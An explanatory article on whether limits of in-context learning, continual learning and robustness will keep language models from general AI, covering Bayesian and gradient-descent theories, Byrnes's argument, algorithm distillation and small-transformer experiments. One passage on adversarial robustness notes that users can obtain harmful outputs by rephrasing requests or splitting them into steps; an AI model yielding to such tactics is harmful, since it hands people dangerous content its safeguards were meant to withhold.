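# Will limits in in-context learning and robustness keep language models from general AI?

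## What the two limits are and why they matter for general AI

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such models write software and answer scientific questions, and when developers connect them to tools, they carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Researchers disagree about whether these models can develop into general AI, meaning a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, including work nobody prepared it for. Much of the disagreement concerns two weaknesses. The first is the limit of in-context learning. A model in use normally cannot change itself, so it learns about a new task only from the text it is given and loses what it learned when that text is gone. The second is a lack of robustness, which means that a model that handles a task well can fail when someone changes the wording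 or a detail that shouldn't matter. Some researchers think these weaknesses will keep language models from becoming general AI. Others expect larger models, new training methods or AI-assisted research to remove them.

### From training to use

A language model is a neural network, consisting of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next, and these weights hold what the model has learned in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set the weights, starting with pretraining. The model predicts each next piece of a huge body of text, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right continuation more likely. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds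 of thousands of specialised chips.

Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. They also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training procedure rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. The reward can be based on people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on a check of whether the answer is correct. Both steps change the model's weights.

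A model's weights stay fixed after release, but its context changes from one use to the next. The context is the text a model can read while producing an answer, which includes instructions, documents, the conversation so far and the model's own intermediate reasoning. Developers measure its maximum length, called the context window, in tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI's GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens in 2020. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI news site Transformer, several models had windows of one to two million tokens by early 2026. A harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

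Although a model's weights stay fixed while people use it, developers keep fine-tuning it after release and connect it to databases of recent facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes updates that avoid repeating the full pretraining, so Transformer overstates the work involved when it describes such an update as retraining on all the old material plus the new. Users cannot make these updates themselves, and telling the model that an answer was wrong does not change its weights. Anthropic's model Claude can appear to remember a user from an earlier conversation, but only because the software stores notes in a separate database that the model can consult.

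### Learning from the context

Suppose a user types three pairs of invented words and the beginning of a fourth: plim → plimoka, dorv → dorvoka, sult → sultoka, kefa → … A capable model continues with "kefaoka", even though nobody trained it on this rule. This is in-context learning, which means doing a task better because of examples, documents or experience in the context, without any change to the weights.

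*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, made the ability widely known. It tested the model with an instruction alone ("zero-shot"), an instruction and one worked example ("one-shot"), or as many examples as the context window would hold, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). Fine-tuning, the usual alternative at the time, required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each new task. In one demonstration, the context defined a "whatpu" as a small, furry animal native to Tanzania and used the word in a sentence. The model then received definitions of other made-up words and wrote a plausible sentence using each.

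It was unclear from the start whether this counts as learning. Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learned a task from scratch or recognised one it had already seen in pretraining. They thought of these as two ends of a spectrum, with tasks using nonsense words probably near the from-scratch end and translation certainly not. The invented pairs above involve some of both. The ending "-oka" is new, so the model can only have got it from the context, but adding an ending to a word is a common pattern in ordinary text. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) built a theory around recognition, in which the model infers a concept that the examples share. A textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), likewise ties success to the quality of the prompt and to abilities gained in pretraining.

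The distinction matters because a model that only recognises tasks depends on its training having covered them. Training may cover much professional work, but work that is new to everyone is harder to cover.

### Continual learning and catastrophic forgetting

A model loses what it learned in context when the context ends, however well it learned it. If a user types "kefa →" in a new conversation, the model is no more able to apply the "-oka" rule than it was before the earlier conversation. Continual learning would fill this gap. It is the ability to improve through a sequence of experiences after the main training has ended, while keeping earlier abilities.

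The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the classical version of the problem. A model learns tasks one after another, and at task *k* it should keep the sum of its expected errors on tasks 1 to *k* low, without free access to the data from earlier tasks. The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when new training overwrites the weights they depend on. This happens because many abilities share the same weights, so a change that improves one can damage others. Researchers describe a trade-off between plasticity, the capacity to learn something new, and stability, the capacity to keep what has been learned. A released model with fixed weights is an extreme case, because it is perfectly stable but can learn new things only within its context.

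People also forget, but mostly gradually, and learning to park does not usually make them forget how to steer. *Transformer* attributes the difference to the brain having a hippocampus that stores new memories quickly, in fairly separate groups of neurons, and a neocortex that changes slowly.

People who argue over whether continual learning is close to solved may mean different things by the term. *Transformer* counts only updates to a model's weights as learning and considers stored notes a workaround. Hou and colleagues also count memories and libraries of reusable skills that accumulate in the harness. They require only that something about the system remain different after the query ends. By that standard, the three word pairs produce no continual learning, but a harness that writes "add -oka" in a file and supplies the file next time produces a little. Bing Liu, a computer scientist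 at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on the subject, sets a much higher standard. He told *Transformer* that to learn at a human level, a system would have to gather its own training data from arbitrary experiences, work out what problem it faces, and absorb new information without overwriting the old.

### Three meanings of robustness

The other weakness has a vaguer name. Researchers use "robustness" for at least three properties, and a model can have one without the others.

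Robustness mainly means that performance holds up when the wording, details or surroundings of a task change. If the user of the invented words replaces the arrow with "becomes", the model should still answer "kefaoka". In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this by dividing accuracy on the altered tasks by accuracy on the originals and capping the result at 1. An AI agent (a model that acts through tools) that solves 80 of 100 tasks, but only 60 after rewording, would score 0.75. The paper applies the same ratio to rewording, to changes in the environment such as reordered data fields, and to faults such as a tool that stops responding. Tests that compare scores on original and altered versions of a task are called perturbation tests. They create distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases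 it meets, in a controlled way.

Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs that someone chose because they cause failure. The altered text may look much the same as in an ordinary perturbation test, but it is selected differently. Suppose a model handles 999 of 1,000 rewordings correctly. A typical user will rarely notice a problem, but an attacker who tries all 1,000 will find the one that causes a failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps. Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks from their measurements and study only natural variation and accidental faults.

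Reliability, in the narrow sense, means succeeding on every repeated attempt at the same task. Language models usually involve some chance, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt has only about a 35% chance of ten successes in a row, if the attempts are independent. Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" as an umbrella term and call this repeatability "consistency". Their score for consistent outcomes is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. It equals 0 when an agent succeeds half the time and 1 when it always succeeds or always fails, so it has to be read together with accuracy.

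Tolerance of change and reliability matter most for general AI, because ordinary work varies constantly and a single mistake often has bad consequences. Adversarial robustness matters more for whether people can deploy a system safely, although people would certainly try to fool a system doing a lawyer's or a banker's job.

The two limits are connected because a model that could retain what it learned from its mistakes might fix some of its robustness failures while in use. A very robust model would have fewer failures to fix, but it would still start each new conversation without anything it had learned in earlier ones.

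### Two definitions of general AI

Whether either limit would keep language models from becoming general AI depends on how general AI is defined. Some definitions are based on performance across occupations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey of specialists and successful forecasters, gives a precise example. The system must be commercially available and "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, measured against how people performed in 2025. Running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

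The other family is based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence this way because developers can produce skill at any known task with enough data or built-in knowledge. He cites an older description of AI as the effort to build machines that can handle unfamiliar tasks for which nobody has prepared them. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that so broad a concept reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence.

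The same limit can keep a system from meeting one definition of general AI but not the other. A model that learns nothing lasting after release might still meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition if its developers had trained it on an enormous range of examples from every office occupation, since that definition keeps the human benchmark fixed at 2025. It would fail the efficiency definition if it needed another vast set of examples for each new kind of task. A system that masters unfamiliar tasks from a handful of examples but fails one attempt in ten at random could do very well on efficiency and still perform worse than a good accountant.

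The occupational definition also allows some fragility, since a system could fail outright on one task in ten in every occupation and still qualify. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sets a stricter standard. Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO* reports that, at an AI summit in New Delhi, he pointed to systems that win gold medals at the mathematical Olympiad but make mistakes on elementary problems phrased in a certain way, and said that a truly general intelligence should not be so uneven.

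Fixed weights could still be an obstacle under the occupational definition if being better than 90% of professionals requires months of learning about one employer, its customers and its unwritten habits. Transformer describes incremental learning as a large part of what makes human workers valuable. A model might be able to rely on long notes instead, but rereading them for every task costs money, and the definition has a cost ceiling.

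### The argument in three premises

The case that either limit will keep language models from general AI needs three premises:

1. Existence: language models have the limit now.
2. Persistence: language models will go on having it.
3. Necessity: general AI requires its removal.

The conclusion follows only if all three hold for the same limit at the same severity. Reworded questions that trip a model up are easy to find, but they show only occasional failure, and people misread questions too. They don't show that the model collapses whenever the wording changes, which would mean it wasn't general.

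The premise that the limits will persist is also ambiguous. It can mean that they will last for some years, which would delay general AI, or for as long as models have this design, which would rule out general AI for that design. The answer also depends on what counts as a language model. If developers add a component that updates its own weights during use, some observers will say that language models overcame the limit, and others that a different kind of system replaced them. That disagreement is about labels and doesn't affect when general AI will arrive.

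Prominent figures in the field disagree mostly about how long language models will lack continual learning. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a June 2025 essay that this lack is a major bottleneck that will last more than a few years, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed. Hassabis said in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026) that continual learning "has not been cracked yet", which concedes that the limit exists but gives little indication of how long it will last. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that his company had some evidence the problem is easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Both work for a company that sells language models. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects continued scaling to produce something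 indistinguishable from human learning without a special solution. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, also quoted by Transformer, argues that models without continual learning would still transform the world. That may well be right, but it is compatible with all three premises, since a technology can transform the world without being general AI.

Different evidence bears on each premise. Evidence on whether the limits exist comes from controlled experiments, benchmarks of new learning, perturbation tests, measurements on long tasks and observations of real use. These results describe particular models in particular harnesses and go out of date within months. Scores can also be too high because the test questions were in the training data (contamination), or too low because the harness is bad.

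A mathematical proof would be the strongest support for the premise that these limits will persist, because it would cover future models as well as present ones, provided they met its assumptions. Attempts to build models that keep learning are also evidence. One method that worked at full scale would refute the premise, while a dozen failures would only make it more likely. Trends and expert forecasts are weaker evidence, since trends can change and forecasters can all be wrong together.

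Tests of models alone cannot show that an ability is necessary for general AI. Hou and colleagues argue that a general intelligence has to update its knowledge and build up skills after deployment because the world and its tasks keep changing. This supports a need for some kind of updating, but it leaves open whether the model must continuously update its own weights or whether notes and a new version every few months would be enough. Under the occupational definition, the answer depends on facts about work, such as how much of a good employee's advantage comes from experience in the job and how often a task is unlike any that came before. Evidence from models used in real workplaces bears on those facts more directly than test scores do.

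## Theory: what a model with fixed weights can learn from its context

No one has proved what a real language model with fixed weights can and cannot learn from its context. Researchers have worked out what happens in simpler systems, and their work has produced two accounts. In one, the model uses the examples in its context to choose among tasks from its pretraining. In the other, it runs a small learning algorithm on the examples while it computes its answer.

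### Choosing among known tasks

Bayesian inference is the standard mathematical rule for revising beliefs from evidence. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis in a set. Evidence then raises the probability of the hypotheses that made it likely and lowers the probability of the others.

Xie and colleagues assume that every pretraining document has a hidden "concept" that governs which words tend to follow which. Short biographies, for instance, usually go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that predicts text well has to work out the concept from the first few sentences. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", it makes the same kind of inference and continues with "Polish". In symbols, with the sum running over all concepts:

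p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

As examples accumulate, the last factor concentrates on one concept, and the model answers according to that concept. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the predictions become as good as possible as the number of examples grows without limit. The examples must carry enough information to outweigh the confusion caused by stringing unrelated sentences together, which is rare in ordinary documents. The model must have learned the statistics of its pretraining text exactly. The right concept must also be among those that generated that text.

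A small calculation shows what can happen when a model lacks the right concept. Suppose a model has to learn the rule *y* = *wx*, where the true slope is *w* = 2, but its pretraining left it with only two possible slopes, *w* = 1 and *w* = 4, each with probability one half. The model treats *y* as having random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Its context contains two points on the true line, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the user asks for *y* at *x* = 3, where the right answer is 6.

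With noise of this kind, the squared errors determine how much each point shifts the odds between the two slopes. At the first point, slope 1 is off by 1 and slope 4 is off by 2, so the odds in favour of slope 1 become e^((4 − 1)/2), or about 4.5 to 1. At the second point, the errors are 2 and 4, which multiplies the odds by e^((16 − 4)/2), or about 403. The model now gives slope 1 a probability of more than 99.9%.

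Averaged over the two slopes, the model's prediction at *x* = 3 is 7.5 with no examples, 4.6 after one and 3.0 after two. The second example more than doubles the error. Further points on the true line only raise the probability the model assigns to slope 1. The model can't learn the true slope, 2, because it gave that slope a starting probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

Xie and colleagues saw a similar failure in an experiment. They generated about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five concepts and trained small models on it. Accuracy rose with more and longer examples in the prompt, but in-context learning failed when they built prompts from five random concepts absent from the training text.

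A real language model's prior covers far more than two slopes or five concepts. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle some unseen concepts by recombining parts it knows, such as a familiar subject with a familiar operation like copying or reordering. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey of explanations, describes later work in which transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) imitated a Bayesian predictor and also handled classes of functions absent from their pretraining. This is compatible with the slope example, because a model that has seen thousands of slopes may learn that any slope is possible and so treat slope 2 as an ordinary case. Controlled experiments can test how much variety this takes.

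The survey also reports a bound of log(*N*)/τ on the in-context error for an idealised mixture of *N* transformers, where τ is the length of the context. Doubling the context halves the bound, while squaring *N* only doubles it. Choosing among a huge number of transformers therefore takes fairly little context in this setting, and the more serious difficulty is that the mixture may not include the right one.

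Real language models may not follow Bayes' rule. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models as a source of expert knowledge, cites evidence from the same year that language models violate the martingale property. Roughly, this property requires that a learner's forecast not change on average when it is given an example drawn from its own predictions. A Bayesian learner must satisfy it whenever the order of the examples carries no information. The theorem about Bayesian learners and the conclusion that they can never reach a missing hypothesis therefore apply to real models only approximately.

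### Gradient descent during a single answer

Language models are trained by gradient descent, which moves the weights slightly at each step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a transformer can carry out such steps on the examples in its context while its own weights stay fixed. This happens during a forward pass, the single run through the model's layers that produces one token.

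Take the same two points, and fit the line *y* = *wx* starting from *w* = 0. Half the sum of the squared errors is

L(*w*) = ½ Σ (*wxᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

Its gradient is Σ (*wxᵢ* − *yᵢ*)*xᵢ*, which equals −Σ *yᵢxᵢ* at *w* = 0. A step of size η against the gradient therefore gives *w* = η Σ *yᵢxᵢ*. To predict the answer for a new input *q*, multiply by *q*:

prediction = η Σ *yᵢ* (*xᵢ* · *q*)

Each known answer *yᵢ* counts in proportion to how well its input matches the new one. (If the inputs are lists of numbers, the dot stands for multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results.)

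Attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from across its context, computes sums of this form. An attention layer produces a "key" and a "value" for every item in the context, and a "query" for the item it is processing. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score, then adds up the values, weighted by their scores. If the keys are the *xᵢ*, the values are the *yᵢ*, the query is *q* and the layer scales the total by η, the output is exactly the prediction after one step of gradient descent.

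In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, the layer also subtracts from each *yᵢ* the part that the new line already explains. The next layer then works on the errors that remain. With η = 0.1 and the query 3, where the true value is 6, the first three layers do the following:

| Layer | *y*-values it receives | Amount it adds | Prediction so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 4 | 0.1 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 3 | 3 |
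| 2 | 1 and 2 | 0.1 × (1×3 + 2×6) = 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.1 × (0.5×3 + 1×6) = 0.75 | 5.25 |

The remaining error halves with every layer, so ten layers would predict about 5.99. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the error over the *N* examples, which divides each step by *N*. In their notation, these numbers correspond to η = 0.2.)

This learner can approach slope 2 without being given a list that includes it. It can use any slope, but it can only fit straight lines through the origin. If the points lay on a curve, more layers would only bring it closer to the best such line. Von Oswald and colleagues widened the range by having another part of the network transform the inputs before the attention layer, and the model could then learn sine waves from ten points. But training had already fixed that transformation. In both accounts, the model uses the context to select from a range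 that its weights determine.

### How close the construction is to a real model

Von Oswald and colleagues first chose the weights by hand, then checked whether ordinary training would find them. They trained a single attention layer on a stream of new regression problems, most with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs. On 10,000 test problems, its predictions almost perfectly matched those of one gradient descent step. Averaging the trained weights with the hand-chosen ones, after a correction for scale, did not make the predictions worse. When the inputs went beyond the range used in training, the layer and gradient descent got worse in the same way. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that no in-context method available to a single layer of this kind does better than one gradient descent step.

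The layer uses linear attention, which leaves the attention scores unchanged. Standard transformers apply softmax, which turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. In experiments by von Oswald and colleagues, a single softmax layer could not match gradient descent, but it came much closer with two attention operations running side by side. They tested small transformers on problems with clean numerical answers, and they expect their findings to explain "only a limited part of a complex process".

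The work therefore shows that a network with fixed weights can learn a rule it has never seen, but not that a language model uses gradient descent to learn when it reads an unfamiliar contract or program.

The construction performs one step of gradient descent per layer, so the number of layers caps the number of steps in a forward pass, however many examples the context holds. This matters for larger problems, since GPT-3 had 96 layers and training a large network can take hundreds of thousands of steps. The cap is not strict, because trained transformers with several layers also rescale the data, and so beat the same number of plain gradient descent steps. Some problems don't need gradient descent. For example, dividing Σ *xᵢyᵢ* = 10 by Σ *xᵢ*² = 5 gives the slope 2 directly. Whether fixed weights are a serious obstacle depends partly on whether more important kinds of learning have similar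 shortcuts.

### Byrnes's case against frozen models

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that they do not. His main example is a Deep Q-network, a neural network that learns to play video games by trial and error, adjusting its weights to better predict which moves will earn points. Suppose developers train a transformer to predict every move such a network makes as it learns the game Breakout over a million steps, starting from random play. They then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play on. Byrnes asks whether it would keep improving over the next ten million moves and arrive at strategies far better than any it had seen.

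Byrnes thinks a transformer with frozen weights would not learn as a Deep Q-network does, even if its context window could hold every move. The Deep Q-network improves because each update starts from the weights produced by all the earlier ones. The transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of such updates in the temporary numbers it computes while reading its context. Byrnes claims that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will have learned after millions of steps is to run those steps, which means changing the weights.

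Byrnes applies this to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter", Dario Amodei's phrase for powerful AI. If a country of human geniuses were sealed off for the equivalent of 100 years, they could found new sciences, because their brains would change as they learned. Byrnes expects that language models with frozen weights could not, however long their context windows were. He accepts that future models might match what the humans could do in one minute, which is too short for people to form many new concepts either. He cites von Oswald and colleagues for the point that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates.

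Another of Byrnes's thought experiments could be run, at least in principle. Developers would remove all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices and vectors, from a model's training text. They would then put linear algebra textbooks in its context and ask questions that go beyond the books. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail because the concepts build on one another. A reader can't understand eigenvectors without understanding matrix multiplication, and a forward pass has a limited number of layers in which to work through such a sequence. A human student who spends months on the same books can understand the later chapters because her brain changes along the way. Byrnes knows of no one who has run the experiment.

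The point about layers is solid, but it applies to transformers, not to all models with fixed weights. A recurrent network, which feeds its internal state back into itself at every step, can perform more operations in sequence on a longer input without changing its weights. Byrnes grants that a recurrent network with a large enough state could in principle imitate another network's learning. He doubts that training would ever find the weights for this, or that the result would be practical to run. His case against frozen models in general therefore depends on an unproven judgement about what training can achieve.

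### Algorithm distillation

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that looks like a direct counterexample to Byrnes. The researchers ran reinforcement learning algorithms, including a Deep Q-network, on many separate tasks and saved the full record of each run, from unskilled early attempts to success. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action from the preceding part of the record. Because the actions improve over the course of a record, a model that predicts them well has to represent the improvement as well as the current level of play. The researchers then froze the transformer's weights and gave it new tasks.

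The distilled model improved by trial and error within its context, and it needed less experience than the algorithms it had imitated. The context had to be long enough to cover several attempts. On a task with ten slot machines, a transformer that had seen only expert play did poorly by comparison. The better machines in that task were mostly odd-numbered in training and mostly even-numbered in the test. The distilled model coped with this reversal better than a rival method, which suggests that it had learned something about how to search, not only where to look.

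The tasks were very narrow, though. In one, an agent looks for an invisible goal in a room of 9 by 9 squares, so there are only 81 possible versions of the task. A model that knows this could search the room and then return to the square that had the goal. In Bayesian terms, it would be choosing among 81 known hypotheses. The transformer's advantage over the original algorithm is also less surprising given that it has already seen many similar tasks, while the original starts each task from nothing. *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper*, an online discussion, raises the possibility that facts like these could explain away the result. It also points out that the model can learn only from the last few attempts, because nothing older fits in its context.

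Byrnes says his claim covers algorithm distillation, and he disputes that the experiment shows what the paper's title suggests. He proposes a stricter test, in which the training records end well before the original algorithm reaches its best play, to see whether the frozen transformer improves beyond the best performance in those records. Laskin and colleagues let the original algorithm run until it had found the best strategy for each training task, so their main procedure does not test this. The experiment shows in-context learning by trial and error within a familiar family of tasks, but it does not refute Byrnes's claim about open-ended improvement.

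Byrnes also makes a broader claim, that no training method, including reinforcement learning, will teach a frozen model to learn continually. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* provides some small-scale evidence against this. In its experiments, networks trained to find their own way of learning a sequence of tasks without forgetting did better than popular earlier methods on Split-MNIST, a benchmark that presents handwritten digits a few classes at a time. The paper also discusses the method's current limitations compared with the best continual learning methods that start from pretrained models. Recognising digits is much simpler than founding a science, but the result makes it less likely that continual learning is impossible for a frozen model.

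### Long chains of reasoning

Byrnes's critics' best reply is that language models produce many tokens before they answer. Each token comes from the last layer and goes back in at the first, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning can perform a sequence of operations thousands of times longer than one forward pass allows. It could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation that suits it, and build on that explanation to understand eigenvectors. The model also keeps the numbers it computed for earlier tokens and can use them when computing later ones. The critics see no deep difference between storing information this way and storing it in updated weights. They add that reinforcement learning could reward models for writing notes they can use later.

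Byrnes answers that notes are just more text. At every new token, the model has to process the textbook and the notes together using the same fixed weights. If no possible text could enable a model with those weights to understand eigenvectors in one pass, he argues, writing more text won't help. He agrees that a model with a scratchpad could in principle carry out any computation, much as a clerk could follow instructions without understanding them, but he considers this irrelevant in practice.

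Imitating a learner literally would take far more context than models have, which supports him. If a learner has a million weights and makes a million updates, writing out every new weight takes a trillion numbers, hundreds of thousands of times more than a context window of one or two million tokens can hold. But a model would not need to copy the learner's weights if it could write down the conclusions. "Aim for the gap at the side of the wall" takes up a few tokens and could help as much as thousands of moves of practice in Breakout. People pass on most of mathematics this way, although readers' brains, unlike a model's fixed weights, change as they read.

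The disagreement is therefore about whether a model can put new understanding into words that its fixed weights can use. Success at long programming tasks would not settle the question for Byrnes, who thinks a model trained on billions of lines of code can do them by combining things it already knows. He may be right, but his argument would then imply less about general AI, since much office work may also consist of combining known things. One critic makes this point about AI research, where established fields may already supply most of the concepts needed for further progress.

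### Moving what was learned into the weights

A different solution is to let a model learn something in its context, have it write training examples from what it learned, and fine-tune it on those examples. Its weights would then hold the new knowledge, and the model could build on it in its next context. The developer could repeat the cycle indefinitely.

This is the only one of the three replies that Byrnes explicitly excludes from his claim. Such a system updates its weights with a purpose-built learning algorithm, while his argument concerns models whose weights stay fixed. He separately predicts that a closed group of language models could not get useful new concepts into their own weights this way, but his argument about frozen models doesn't support that prediction. A working system would have to overcome catastrophic forgetting and avoid training on its own mistakes. Developers have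 built early versions, and how well they work is an empirical question.

Even if Byrnes is right, his argument supports the persistence premise only for models whose weights stay fixed. A company that sells language models could accept his argument and respond by updating the weights.

### The architectural argument of Dupoux, LeCun and Malik

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, start from the way developers build whole systems. They write that AI models, once deployed, learn "essentially nothing". In their view, the learning happens in the surrounding organisation, where engineers collect data, decide what to train on and when, measure the results and start again. Children do all of this for themselves. They choose what to pay attention to, switch between watching and trying, and notice when they don't understand. (LeCun also has a separate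 argument, about errors that accumulate over long outputs.)

The paper connects this missing ability to the lack of robustness. Real situations include endless rare cases and change over time, so a larger training set can't remove the mismatch between training and use, according to the paper. Fine-tuning helps, but it requires people, and nothing guarantees that it will work on a system that wasn't designed to adapt.

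As a remedy, Dupoux and colleagues propose an architecture with three parts. System A learns by observation, as a language model does in pretraining. System B learns by acting and seeing what happens, as in reinforcement learning. Today's developers run these two kinds of learning as separate phases in a fixed order. System M would take over the developers' role. It would monitor signals such as prediction errors and uncertainty, and decide from moment to moment where to send data and which part learns.

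Building the parts separately is difficult because each needs the others to work. Dupoux and colleagues therefore suggest two nested loops modelled on development and evolution. A set of numbers φ, comparable to a genome, specifies the starting state of A and B and the whole of M. In the inner loop, A and B learn from an environment for a simulated lifetime under M's control. In the outer loop, an optimiser adjusts φ so that later lifetimes go better. An entire lifetime gives the outer loop only one data point. They estimate that the outer loop would need millions of lifetimes, each with millions of data points, for a total of at least a trillion.

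The paper contains no theorem or experiment showing that language models need such an architecture. "Essentially nothing" is accurate for the weights, but it leaves out in-context learning, which the paper treats as adaptation that users have to bring about by prompting. Dupoux and colleagues mention recent methods that adapt a model while it is in use, but call them "minor variations over an overall rigid system" compared with a child who learns a whole language. That description may have been fair in March 2026, but it is a judgement about the methods of the time. They describe their proposal as a tentative blueprint and think that "fully autonomous, broad scope learning systems" are probably decades away. A system that falls well short of that could still do most office jobs.

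The proposal's System M weakens the case against fixed weights because it stays fixed throughout a lifetime, like a set of instincts. Dupoux and colleagues argue that a fixed M can still support advanced learning, such as learning from conversation or imagination. They therefore accept that a learning procedure can stay the same while what it learns keeps growing. Defenders of in-context learning describe language models similarly, with the fixed weights as the procedure and the context as the part that grows. The two sides disagree about whether a context can hold enough, in a usable enough form, to replace the changing weights in Systems A and B.

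### What theory can and cannot rule out

Some limits follow from the design of current models. A frozen model cannot use information that has left its context unless the harness puts it back. A Bayesian learner cannot learn a hypothesis to which it assigns a prior probability of zero. The number of layers in a transformer limits how many sequential operations it can perform in one forward pass.

The amount a context can hold is a further limit. A context of one million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold at most about 2 megabytes of information, while GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. The comparison is crude, since much of the space in the weights may hold little of value, but it suggests that a context can fit several textbooks and not everything a specialist learns over a career. Files outside the model can store far more, though the model can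 read only one context window's worth at a time.

None of these limits shows that a frozen model will fail at a particular job. To show that, a theorist would need to know how much new learning the job requires, whether text can convey it, and which hypotheses the model's weights leave open. No one can list those hypotheses for a commercial model. The results are even weaker evidence about systems that update their weights, because they all assume fixed weights.

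## Controlled experiments on in-context learning

*Illusion or Algorithm?*, a study of in-context learning, notes that researchers still disagree about whether a model learns a task from its context or recognises it from pretraining. The question is hard to settle with commercial models because no one can list everything in their pretraining text. Experimenters who train small transformers from scratch choose every training task, so they can test the models on one that is certainly new.

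### How many tasks a model must see

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on linear regression problems. Each task was a hidden list of eight slopes, one for each of eight input numbers. The transformer saw up to 16 noisy examples and had to predict the next answer. The researchers varied the number of distinct training tasks but trained every model on 128 million sequences of examples. They tested each model on its training tasks and on new tasks drawn at random in the same way.

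They compared the results with two ideal predictors. One is a Bayesian learner that considers only the training tasks and weights each by how well it fits the examples. The other is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that treats every slope as possible but leans towards small ones. With a single slope, it estimates

*w* = Σ *xᵢyᵢ* / (Σ *xᵢ*² + σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. In the earlier example, with the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a noise variance of 1, this gives *w* = 10/(5 + 1), or about 1.67. The prediction at *x* = 3 is then 5.0, closer to the right answer of 6 than the 3.0 of the Bayesian learner that knew only the slopes 1 and 4. Further examples bring ridge regression closer still.

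With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the Bayesian learner, doing as well as possible on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the Bayesian learner could. A model that assumes every task is one of the training tasks would score best on the training objective, so the transformer generalised because it failed to reach that optimum.

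The turning point came between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ pretraining tasks (16,384 and 32,768). More training on the same tasks made the model better at new tasks when the number was above this threshold, but made it fit those same tasks more closely when the number was below it. Raventós and colleagues concluded that Bayesian inference over the pretraining tasks cannot fully explain in-context learning.

In this experiment, making the network larger by adding layers or widening it raised the number of tasks needed, perhaps because a larger network can memorise more of them. Weight decay, a common technique that pushes weights towards zero during training, lowered that number.

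### Tasks outside the training range

The new tasks in that experiment came from the same distribution as the old ones, but Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, held back a whole region of tasks. Each task was a list of ten slopes, which they treated as a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. Training tasks came only from a cap around one pole. The cap's size is the angle between the pole and the cap's edge, so a 15° cap contains very similar tasks, a 90° cap is half the sphere and a 180° cap is all of it. They trained 12 models on caps of different sizes, with up to 50 examples in each context, and tested them on tasks from narrow bands between one pole and the other.

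Models trained on caps smaller than about 120° learned a specialised solution that worked well inside the cap and got worse outside it. Models trained on larger caps did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. Noise in the answers raised this threshold to about 135°. Specialisation helped when the context held only a few examples. In that case, models trained on smaller caps beat ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line, on tasks from their own region.

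A Bayesian learner whose prior covers only the cap can at best pick the nearest task on the cap's edge. The transformers began to outperform such a learner at a cap size of about 45°, well below the size at which they switched to a general solution.

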